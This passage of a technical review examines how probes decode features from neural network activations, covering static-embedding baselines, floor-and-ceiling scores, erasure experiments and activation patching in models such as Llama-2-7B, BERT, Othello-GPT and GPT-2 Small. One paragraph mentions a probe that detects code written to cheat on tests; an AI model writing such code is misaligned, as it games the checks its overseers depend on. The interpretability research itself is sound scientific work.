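Language models may contribute partly by identifying which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish San Jose in California from San Jose in Costa Rica, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec. It has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these entity vectors with GloVe and two transformer language models, the smaller of which is Pythia-2.8B, for the names that have an entity vector.

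| | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates and Llama-2-7B's on year of death. But their median error for places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two representations can have the same R² even when one is much more precise for most places.

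The comparison also favors the entity vectors because someone has to look up the right article first, whereas the transformer receives only the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that, once we know which place a name refers to, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance.

Barenholtz also looked for words that might explain the signal. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Southern places are closer to "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but the similarity of place names to a single word correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

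### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

A map should show more than which country a city is in. Gurnee and Tegmark had already worried that their probes might rely on countries alone. Barenholtz shows that a predictor given only each place's country can reach an R² of about 0.96 by guessing the average position of that country's training examples. For historical figures, whose dates span nearly 2,800 years, a predictor given only the century reaches an R² that rounds to 1.00. An R² of 0.88 is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country.

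To test for such knowledge, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation gave a correlation above 0.12 between predicted and true years of death on the full test set. Barenholtz concludes that most of the transformer's advantage comes from coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide.

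For places, another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that the activations contain more than this result shows. After removing everything in them that a linear function of the country label could predict, Barenholtz trained a new probe on the remainder. It ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe probably did worse because most of the variance is between countries, so it fit the data best by separating countries. Llama-2-7B thus carries a fair amount of information about positions within countries, and the static vectors account for only part of it. For dates, the same analysis found a correlation within centuries of only 0.13, which fell to 0.03 after removing what static vectors could predict.

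The hardest test removed a whole continent from the probe's training data and then used the probe to predict the locations of that continent's cities. Every representation failed this test. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 on a random split to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average. The probe misplaced half the places in the Americas by more than 150 degrees of longitude. GloVe, Word2Vec, Pythia and the entity vectors also had negative scores.

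This is good evidence that the probes had not found an axis for longitude that works everywhere, though one may still exist. With the Americas missing, the training data contain few places far to the west, and many combinations of activations will fit the other continents equally well, so the probe can't pick out the one that would extend correctly to the Americas. Gurnee and Tegmark's easier test, which removed one country at a time, gave results well above chance for their largest model. Llama-2-7B also did somewhat better on dates, with an R² of 0.19 when Barenholtz removed one of five historical periods at a time. GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors all scored below zero on that test.

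Barenholtz's result counts against inferring something beyond word associations from the probe's accuracy. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack models of the world, and acknowledges that the comparisons can't distinguish a richer set of associations from something of a different kind. The comparisons include no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B, while Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results came from a model ten times that size. The result also has a conceptual limit, because at Baker and colleagues' Level 1, a static vector that predicts latitude represents it just as the activations do.

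### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two recent claims about internal states. One, by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, was that 25 language models have a "pain axis", a direction in the activations that separates sentences about painful situations from sentences about fear, sadness, neutral events and other controls. Barenholtz represented each sentence by the average of its static word embeddings and measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control (0.5 is chance). The averaged embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. An independent review had concluded that vocabulary didn't explain the separation, because counting keywords reached only 0.73. That inference no longer holds, since averaged embeddings also ignore word order and context and score much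 higher.

Tagliabue and colleagues had also taken the small overlap between their pain and fear directions as a sign that the pain direction was specific to pain. In a revised version, they found that the overlap depends on which control sentences are used. Their original method subtracted the average of controls that included the fear sentences, which makes the two directions less similar. When they used neutral sentences instead, the cosine similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.58. Static embeddings show the same pattern.

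The language models distinguished pain from intense positive experiences better than averaged word vectors did. All 25 models separated the two, while the word vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. This comparison controls for arousal, so it tests whether a direction picks up pain or merely intensity. Here the models do seem to contain something that averaged word vectors lack.

The other claim concerned emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions, without naming the emotion or using its synonyms, and then decoded the emotion from the activations. Because they did not release the stories, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had produced with a different model and the same instructions. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion 41–51% of the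 time on new topics, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. In a separate collection of Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

Stories written without the word "desperate" can still mention arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages, so banning the word can't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. But Barenholtz tested the writing instructions, not Claude's activations on its own stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied a single quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording nearly constant, and changed the model's behavior by editing its activations. Averaged word vectors can't test either result.

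### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Static embeddings are one possible comparison, but the right one depends on the question. A raw score also varies with the test data. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe solved 75% of one set of word analogies but fewer than 30% of a larger set. Garg (2026) proposes a common scale for such scores in an October preprint, *How High Is 0.6?*

The researcher first declares some simple information O, which is part of the full input I or a summary of it. The floor is the best score that a predictor could achieve from O, and the ceiling is the best it could achieve from I. For a continuous property T, they are

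floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T).

Var(T|O) is the variance in T that remains once we know O, and E averages it over all cases. Because a network computes its activations from I, no probe can beat the ceiling. This turns Pimentel and colleagues' inequality into a reference point that researchers can estimate. Headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

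U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For properties that fall into categories, such as the state of a square, accuracy replaces R².

Garg tested the scale on a task with known reference points. A small transformer estimated an effect from several simulated studies of it, given each study's result and sampling variance. The best estimate gives more weight to more precise studies, but the right weights also depend on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer from the scatter of the results. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight and used the sampling variances alone as the simple information.

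| | Ordinary data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe, R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The noisier data revealed less about the feature, and the network's activations contained about the same share of what could still be found. The probe's R² alone would wrongly suggest that the representation broke down. Conditional probing would be misleading too, because with linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

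Headroom can disappear for two reasons. The simple information may be nearly enough to predict the hidden quantity, which makes the baseline hard to beat, or the full input may reveal little about that quantity, which limits how well any decoder can do. In both cases, a probe can provide almost no evidence that the network computed anything.

### Othello on the new scale

Othello suits this method because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg's simple information consists of whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how many moves ago. It doesn't account for flipped discs, so the headroom is the part of the board that depends on flips.

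For the labels black, white and empty, this floor is 0.80, and Garg's linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached 0.74:

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The linear probe did worse than a baseline that remembers each disc's original color and ignores every capture. Li and colleagues' best linear probe, with an accuracy of 79.6%, would have roughly matched that baseline. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, which closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

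With the labels "mine", "theirs" and empty, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.986, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. This result is hard to explain unless the network's activations reflect captures. Conditional probing also supports this, since adding the activations to the simple information improved accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs" but did not improve it for black and white.

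The normalized score depends heavily on which simple information sets the floor. When that information includes only the square's position and the number of moves so far, the floor for black and white falls to 0.62, and the same linear probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg notes that adding a rule of thumb for guessing flips would raise the floor and lower the normalized scores.

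### What names and wording reveal

Garg computed a baseline for Gurnee and Tegmark's data from spelling alone, by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name. It scored 0.61 for places around the world and 0.60 for year of death. This is slightly better than the averaged word vectors did, although spelling carries no information about which words occur together. Much of either baseline's score may therefore come from recognizing the kind of name, such as Spanish or Polish.

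The table shows how the evidence from Llama-2-7B changes with the baseline. Garg computed the normalized scores for spelling. The other normalized scores come from applying the same formula to Barenholtz's results, with the ceiling set to 1 throughout.

| Baseline | Places: baseline R² | Places: share recovered | Year of death: baseline R² | Year of death: share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 70% | 0.60 | 46% |
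| fastText vectors, averaged | 0.59 | 71% | 0.57 | 50% |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | About 50% | 0.80 | 10% or less |

The entity vectors aren't strictly a floor in Garg's sense, because they contain knowledge that isn't in the name. They are still a demanding comparison, and the transformer has an advantage over them on coordinates but almost none on dates.

New York City gives a much clearer negative result. Its place names often contain a borough or a number, and spelling alone reaches 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The published probes reached 0.22 for Llama-2-7B and 0.36 for the largest model. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form spatial models of a city, but a larger model could also make better use of the cues in names. For the release dates of songs, films and books, spelling alone reaches only 0.16, and the largest model's probe recovers 86% of the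 headroom.

Garg also examined work by Marks and Tegmark, who had found linear directions that separate true statements from false ones. For most of their datasets, the wording alone predicts truth hardly better than chance. But for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording alone predicts truth with 97–99% accuracy. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of number statement therefore shows almost nothing about the network.

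Testing a probe on a different kind of statement is more informative, because cues in the wording of one dataset rarely carry over to another. A wording-based predictor trained on the number statements was right about 49% of translations from Spanish to English, while the published probes were right about 97%, so word patterns in the training statements can't explain the probes' success. But other transfers went badly. Probes trained on statements that a city is in a certain country were right about 75% of the negated versions in a model with 13 billion parameters, but only 37% in one with 70 billion. The direction found in the larger model evidently wasn't a general truth direction, and comparing a probe with the floor doesn't reveal that kind of error.

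The weakest evidence is for a chatbot's internal model of its user. Chen and colleagues decoded a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 94–98%. A predictor that sees only the wording of the conversation reaches 92–98%, and each published score lies within that predictor's margin of error. Language models had played the users, with instructions to reflect these attributes, so the text revealed them. Garg stresses that this neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user. The normalized score also becomes unstable when the text-only floor is this close to 100%. For education, the probe reaches 96% and the floor is 97%, which gives a score of −0.24.

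All these figures for language models are approximate. Nobody knows how well an ideal predictor could place a city from its name, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score. A better predictor of the property from spelling or wording would raise the floor and lower the score further. Garg took the language-model probe results from published work and recomputed only the one for New York, which matched. The Othello probes were new but trained on fewer positions than the original probes, which probably lowered their accuracy.

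### Scores at the floor and above it

The junction network from the beginning shows how both outcomes can mislead. Suppose the simple information is the number of red pixels in the camera image, and that this number is always enough to tell whether the light is red. The floor for the light is then 100%, so even a perfect probe on unit h1 cannot beat it and provides no evidence that the network computed anything. Yet h1 determines the output, and on Dretske's and Millikan's theories it represents the light.

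The red pixels predict rain correctly in 90 of 100 scenes. A probe on h1 also scores 90%, so it recovers none of the 10-point headroom, which is a sound reason not to call h1 a rain detector. A probe on h2 is right in all 100 scenes and recovers all of the headroom, even though the network never uses h2.

A network may therefore represent a property even when a probe scores no higher than the floor. The property may be so plain in the input that no probe could show the network's contribution, as with the role-played users. Or the researcher may have chosen labels that don't match the network's own format, as with black and white in Othello-GPT. Such a score does undermine the claim that the network learned the property in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because the floor measures how well a simple function can recover the property from the input.

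If a probe scores above the baseline, the activations make something available that the baseline does not. That may still be a richer association that the researcher didn't think to include. Garg recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe scores, and reporting a series of baselines that include progressively more information. Barenholtz recommends testing cases where the property conflicts with the usual associations of the words. A story might set a town with a Spanish name in Norway. If a probe trained on real places put the town in Norway, neither the name's spelling nor the words that usually appear near it could explain the result. Even then, the network might not use the location.

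## Does the network use the features that can be decoded?

Even if a probe beats every baseline, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. One way to test this is to train a network on a task for which a property is useless and check whether a probe can still decode that property. Another is to erase the property from a trained network and measure how much worse the output gets.

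### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Tense could help with this task, so they made it useless by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

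For one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training in which tense couldn't help with the task (chance is 50%). The researchers repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and then for the object. Across four types of network and all three properties, the scores after the two kinds of training never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points. The networks with ordinary training may well have used tense, but the probe's score would have been about the same if they hadn't.

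Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy in decoding tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same type of network. The remaining information was again about equally decodable whether or not the task needed it.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and its presence was unrelated to the right answer. Probes could still detect whether the "c" was present well above chance. Smaller networks did the task just as well, but the irrelevant letter was harder to decode from them.

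### Erasing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They used iterative null space projection, the method Harding examined, which repeatedly deletes the directions a probe uses. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so it predicted 94% of them correctly before any erasure.

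| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 76% (11%) | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 90% (13%) | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92% (32%) | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 133 | 93% | 83% |
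| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could locate phrase boundaries fairly well, yet erasing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt performance.

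Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the method deleted far more directions for some than for others. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs these relations to predict words, but removing 738 random directions hurt word prediction almost as much. They also gave the erased labels back to BERT as extra input and retrained its final step. Word prediction then recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had probably removed other information too.

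In another version, BERT predicted hidden words, as it does in training. Erasing information about parts of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". The erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode parts of speech accurately only toward the last layers. So the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the one where the information matters most.

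### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Harding warned that deleting a probe's directions may also delete other properties. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe that gave some weight to other properties even though the setup made it as easy as possible to learn only the intended one.

The junction network shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a researcher trains the rain probe with a penalty on large weights, which is common practice. Because red lights tend to go with rain, the probe can keep its weights small by relying on both units, for instance with weights in the proportion 1 to 2 for h1 and h2. In a rainy scene with a red light, both units are 1, and deleting the probe's direction gives

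(1, 1) − (3/5)(1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2).

The first unit, h1, has fallen from 1 to 0.4. If the network reports a red light only when h1 is above 0.5, it now makes a mistake in 45 of the 100 scenes, although it never used h2. The remaining activity still predicts rain with 90% accuracy, so iterative null space projection would remove the remaining direction too, and with it all information about the light.

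### Splitting a truth probe into components

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a probe's signal affect a model's behavior. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to respond incorrectly to true and false statements, and it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

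The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, or components, from a fixed set of 16,384. They ranked the components by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one.

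The table shows the results of deleting 16 components at a time. The "learned selection" is a set of components chosen to reproduce the probe's reading, taking into account how active each component is.

| Components deleted | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
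| Highest effect on the answer, by the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the components most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output about three times as much as deleting those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. A component's weight in the probe therefore poorly predicts its effect on the model. However, the learned selection also came from the probe and changed the most answers, so a probe can help locate the components that affect them.

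The weights also depend on how the researcher trains the probe. Tiwari and colleagues fitted several probes by logistic regression, all with at least 98% accuracy on their training data. The probe with no penalty on large weights and the one with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 most heavily weighted components.

Deleting the truth probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the direction affects what the model says. Whether the model uses the direction to track truth is less clear. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the 16 components high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" 710 times before the deletion, so its answers tracked truth only weakly, even though the probe tracked it almost perfectly. The deleted components may only push the model toward answering "True". The main results also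 come from only one model and one layer.

### Reading a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm. They distinguish three claims about a property:

- It is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind as its training data.
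- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after researchers change the inputs that determine the property.
- It is steerable if editing the activations so that the probe reads a new value makes the network act as it would if the property really had that value.

The researchers trained a probe to predict the fraction of the task's time that remained. At the first layer of the network's language model, the probe reached an R² of 0.95. The researchers then changed one noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the same images. A robot that is moving a pear has made no progress with the apple, yet the probe's prediction hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

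They trained another probe at layer 10, adding examples with swapped instructions that they labeled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this result as strong decodability, although their definition rules out retraining. The probe may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's movements.

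To test steerability, they edited the first layer with

z̃ = z + (Δ/‖w‖²)w,

where z is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and Δ the desired change in its reading. This moves the reading by exactly Δ, since w·w = ‖w‖². They tried to advance the reading by a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task.

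Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is not steerable, but acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of edit. Because the edit had disappeared by the next layer, the experiment hardly tested what the network would do if its later layers registered more progress.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence of unused information. When the researchers named a different fruit in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials, even though a probe could distinguish matching from mismatched instructions using the activations at layer 10.

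Decoding progress could still be useful to the people operating the robot. The researchers used the first-layer probe to detect when blurred, noisy, discolored or partly blocked images stalled progress. It distinguished disrupted trials from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96, although they hadn't trained it on any disrupted images.

### Attacking the board probe in chess networks

Karvonen's edits suggested that chess networks use the board that probes decode. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about most of their 24 chess networks. They had each network play against a program that makes only legal moves but tries to provoke an illegal reply. One version chooses the move that gives some illegal reply the highest probability. Another chooses the move that makes a linear board probe as inaccurate as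 possible. If the network relies on the board that the probe decodes, the second attack should work well.

The decoded board probably has some connection with the network's choice of moves, though this is not apparent from the overall success rates of the attacks. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, the first attack succeeded 97% of the time, random legal moves 67% and the attack on the probe 54%. But these figures include cases in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. If we count only illegal moves, the rates are 45% for the first attack, 13% for the attack on the probe and 9% for random moves. The attack on the probe caused more illegal moves than random play did in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though sometimes only slightly more.

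The experiments with joint training support Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion better. They trained half of the networks both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. For the network above, this raised the probe's accuracy on pieces from 88% to 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded 98% of the time. When the attack on the probe led this network to make an illegal move, the move was illegal even on the decoded board in 95% of cases.

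However, all these probes read the last layer. After that layer, the network only has to convert its activations into probabilities for the next part of a move, so it has already done most of any computation it uses to work out legal moves. A board that can be decoded there may be left over from earlier layers that used it. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in layers with more processing still to come, so the two sets of results are compatible. A claim that a network uses a decoded board therefore needs to specify the layer.

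### Why networks carry information they do not use

Brains also seem to contain decodable information that doesn't guide behavior. Grootswagers and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that an object's category can be decoded from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorize the object. This agrees with the shape experiment by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, and Ritchie and colleagues' caution about that experiment applies here too.

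We should expect a network's activations to contain information it doesn't use, because processing an input doesn't automatically remove what is irrelevant. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A of random numbers, giving activations h = Ax. If there are at least as many activations as inputs, another matrix multiplication can almost always recover x exactly from h. Any property that was a weighted sum of the inputs is then also a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe can decode it perfectly, even though the layer was never trained to represent it.

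Training optimizes a network's outputs, so information the network doesn't need can remain if it doesn't interfere with them. Removing it would require weights that cancel it out, and learning those weights often wouldn't improve the outputs. Large networks also have plenty of room for unneeded information, which may explain why Ravichander and colleagues found less of it in smaller networks.

A probe can also decode properties that correlate with those the network computes, just as rain was partly decodable from the junction network's unit for red lights. So if a network computes a few useful properties, a probe can decode many others, in addition to whatever the network has preserved from the input.

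Some information may also have been more important earlier in training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues followed 12 properties through the training of two language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). At each stage, they measured how well probes could decode a property and what share of the prediction error's sensitivity to the activations lay along the probe's directions. For parts of speech, this share peaked early and then declined, while decodability rose and leveled off.

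This suggests that a property can remain decodable after the pressure to learn it has weakened. But the sensitivity remained above that of a control with random labels. The measure also covers only small changes to the activations, and removing the property entirely might still do a lot of damage.

### When an ablation changes nothing

A network may use a property even if erasing it has no effect, because a backup may produce the same output, as in Yetman's example of the house fire with two causes. Real networks have backups. Hu and colleagues describe research in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the removal of attention heads, though how much they compensated depended on the input. When Elazar and colleagues let BERT see every word and erased parts of speech from one of its first seven layers, probes at later layers could decode them almost as well as before.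 The erasure had removed only what linear probes could read, and later layers could rebuild the property from the rest.

Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing the area in only one hemisphere would have made it seem less important than it is. Ablations can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, but permanent damage to the same region has only temporary effects.

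An ablation can also fail to remove the information. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe that detects computer code written to cheat on tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and deleting the autoencoder's components therefore hardly changed the probe's output on the full activations, so the researchers didn't treat the result as evidence about whether the network uses the feature. A null result is more convincing if the researcher has confirmed that several kinds of probe fail after the ablation and that later layers don't restore the information.

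The effect of erasing a feature can also depend on the inputs. Erasing information about where phrases end did not lower BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to predict, since it could mostly copy the word. When the word was hidden, the same kind of erasure lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. This small effect suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from its context.

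## What activation patching can prove about representation

Activation patching gives the network a different value of a property. The researcher can then predict a particular new output, which general damage to the network is unlikely to produce. Erasing the property can show that the network performs worse without it, but many other kinds of damage would also have that effect.

### The steps of a patch

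*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The first sentence is the base input and the second is the source input. The researcher copies the activations of one component, such as the output of an attention head, from the source run into the base run. If that component carries the landmark's location, the model should now answer "Paris".

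How much a patch proves depends on which component it replaces. If the researcher replaces all the activations from which the model computes its next word, the answer has to become "Paris", whatever the individual activations represent. A patch provides better evidence if it replaces less, and better still if the researcher predicts an output that differs from the model's normal answers to both inputs. Hu and colleagues note that the result can also vary with how the researcher alters the input and measures the effect.

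### When a network matches an algorithm

A theory called causal abstraction makes such predictions systematic. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a system carries out a particular algorithm.

Their main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike. Two pairs are alike if both contain matching shapes or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (step B1), checks whether the second pair matches (step B2), and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

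Suppose both pairs match in the base input and neither matches in the source input. The right answer for both inputs is "yes". If we run the algorithm on the base but take the result of B1 from the source, the first pair counts as different and the second as matching, so the answer becomes "no". If part of a network corresponds to B1, copying that part's activations from the source run into the base run should also produce "no".

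Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. The network matches the algorithm if every permitted swap gives the algorithm's result:

τ(Nᵢ) = A_ω(i).

Here Nᵢ is the network's state after intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, A_ω(i) is the algorithm's state after it, and τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's. In practice, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

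This standard is stricter than matching the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only produces the same outputs as a model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's.

A small network, adapted from one by Geiger and colleagues, shows how a part can correspond to a step. Each shape is coded as 0 or 1. For the first pair, the network computes

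p = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and q = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

If the shapes match, p and q are both 0, and if they differ, one of the two is 1. Let a be p + q for the first pair and b be p + q for the second. The network answers "no" if |a − b| is greater than 0.99(a + b), which happens when exactly one of the pairs matches.

Suppose the first pair is (1, 0) in the base input and (0, 1) in the source input, and the two values in the second pair match in both. The values in the first pair differ in both inputs, so B1 is the same in both and swapping it should change nothing. As expected, copying p and q together leaves the answer at "no". But copying p alone makes both units 0, and the answer changes to "yes". This proves that p affects the answer, but only p and q together correspond to B1.

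Groups of units in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's steps this neatly. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the shape task and found no groups that matched. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the activity by weighted sums of units. Distributed alignment search automates this by adjusting a set of directions until swapping activity along them gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

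### Controlling the output through an idle unit

Such a search can find a direction that controls the output even though the network never uses it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units:

u = x, v = 0, w = x, and output = 2v + w.

The network copies its input to its output through unit w alone. Unit u also carries the input but has no connection to the output, and unit v has a strong connection to the output but is 0 for every input.

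Patching along a direction d of length 1 replaces only the part of the activity that lies along d:

h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · d] d.

Let x be −1 in the base and 1 in the source. If we consider only u and v, the base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Take the direction (1, 1), which becomes d = (1, 1)/√2 when we scale it to length 1. The difference has a component of √2 along d, and √2 times d is (1, 1). The patched state is therefore

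(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Unit v has risen from 0 to 1, which raises the output from −1 to 1, the same as the network's output for the source.

| What the patch replaces | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| All of u and v | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The part of u and v along (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| w | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1) in units u and v changes the output just as patching w does. The direction correlates with the input because of u and influences the output because of v, but nothing connects u and v in normal operation. Copying the full values of both units from one run to the other has no effect, because u does not influence the output and v is 0 in both runs.

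Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with the name that occurs only once. Earlier research by others had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. A block of 3,072 units in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part in this.

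The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in this block, and another in the residual stream just after it. Their base and source sentences differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much of its preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

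| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

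The block passes its activity on through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions can't affect anything later. Patching along the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions had no effect, as expected, but removing that part eliminated most of the direction's effect. That part played the role of unit u. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream worked almost as well without the part that doesn't affect the later heads.

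The researchers could still find an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one can't show that training put the feature there.

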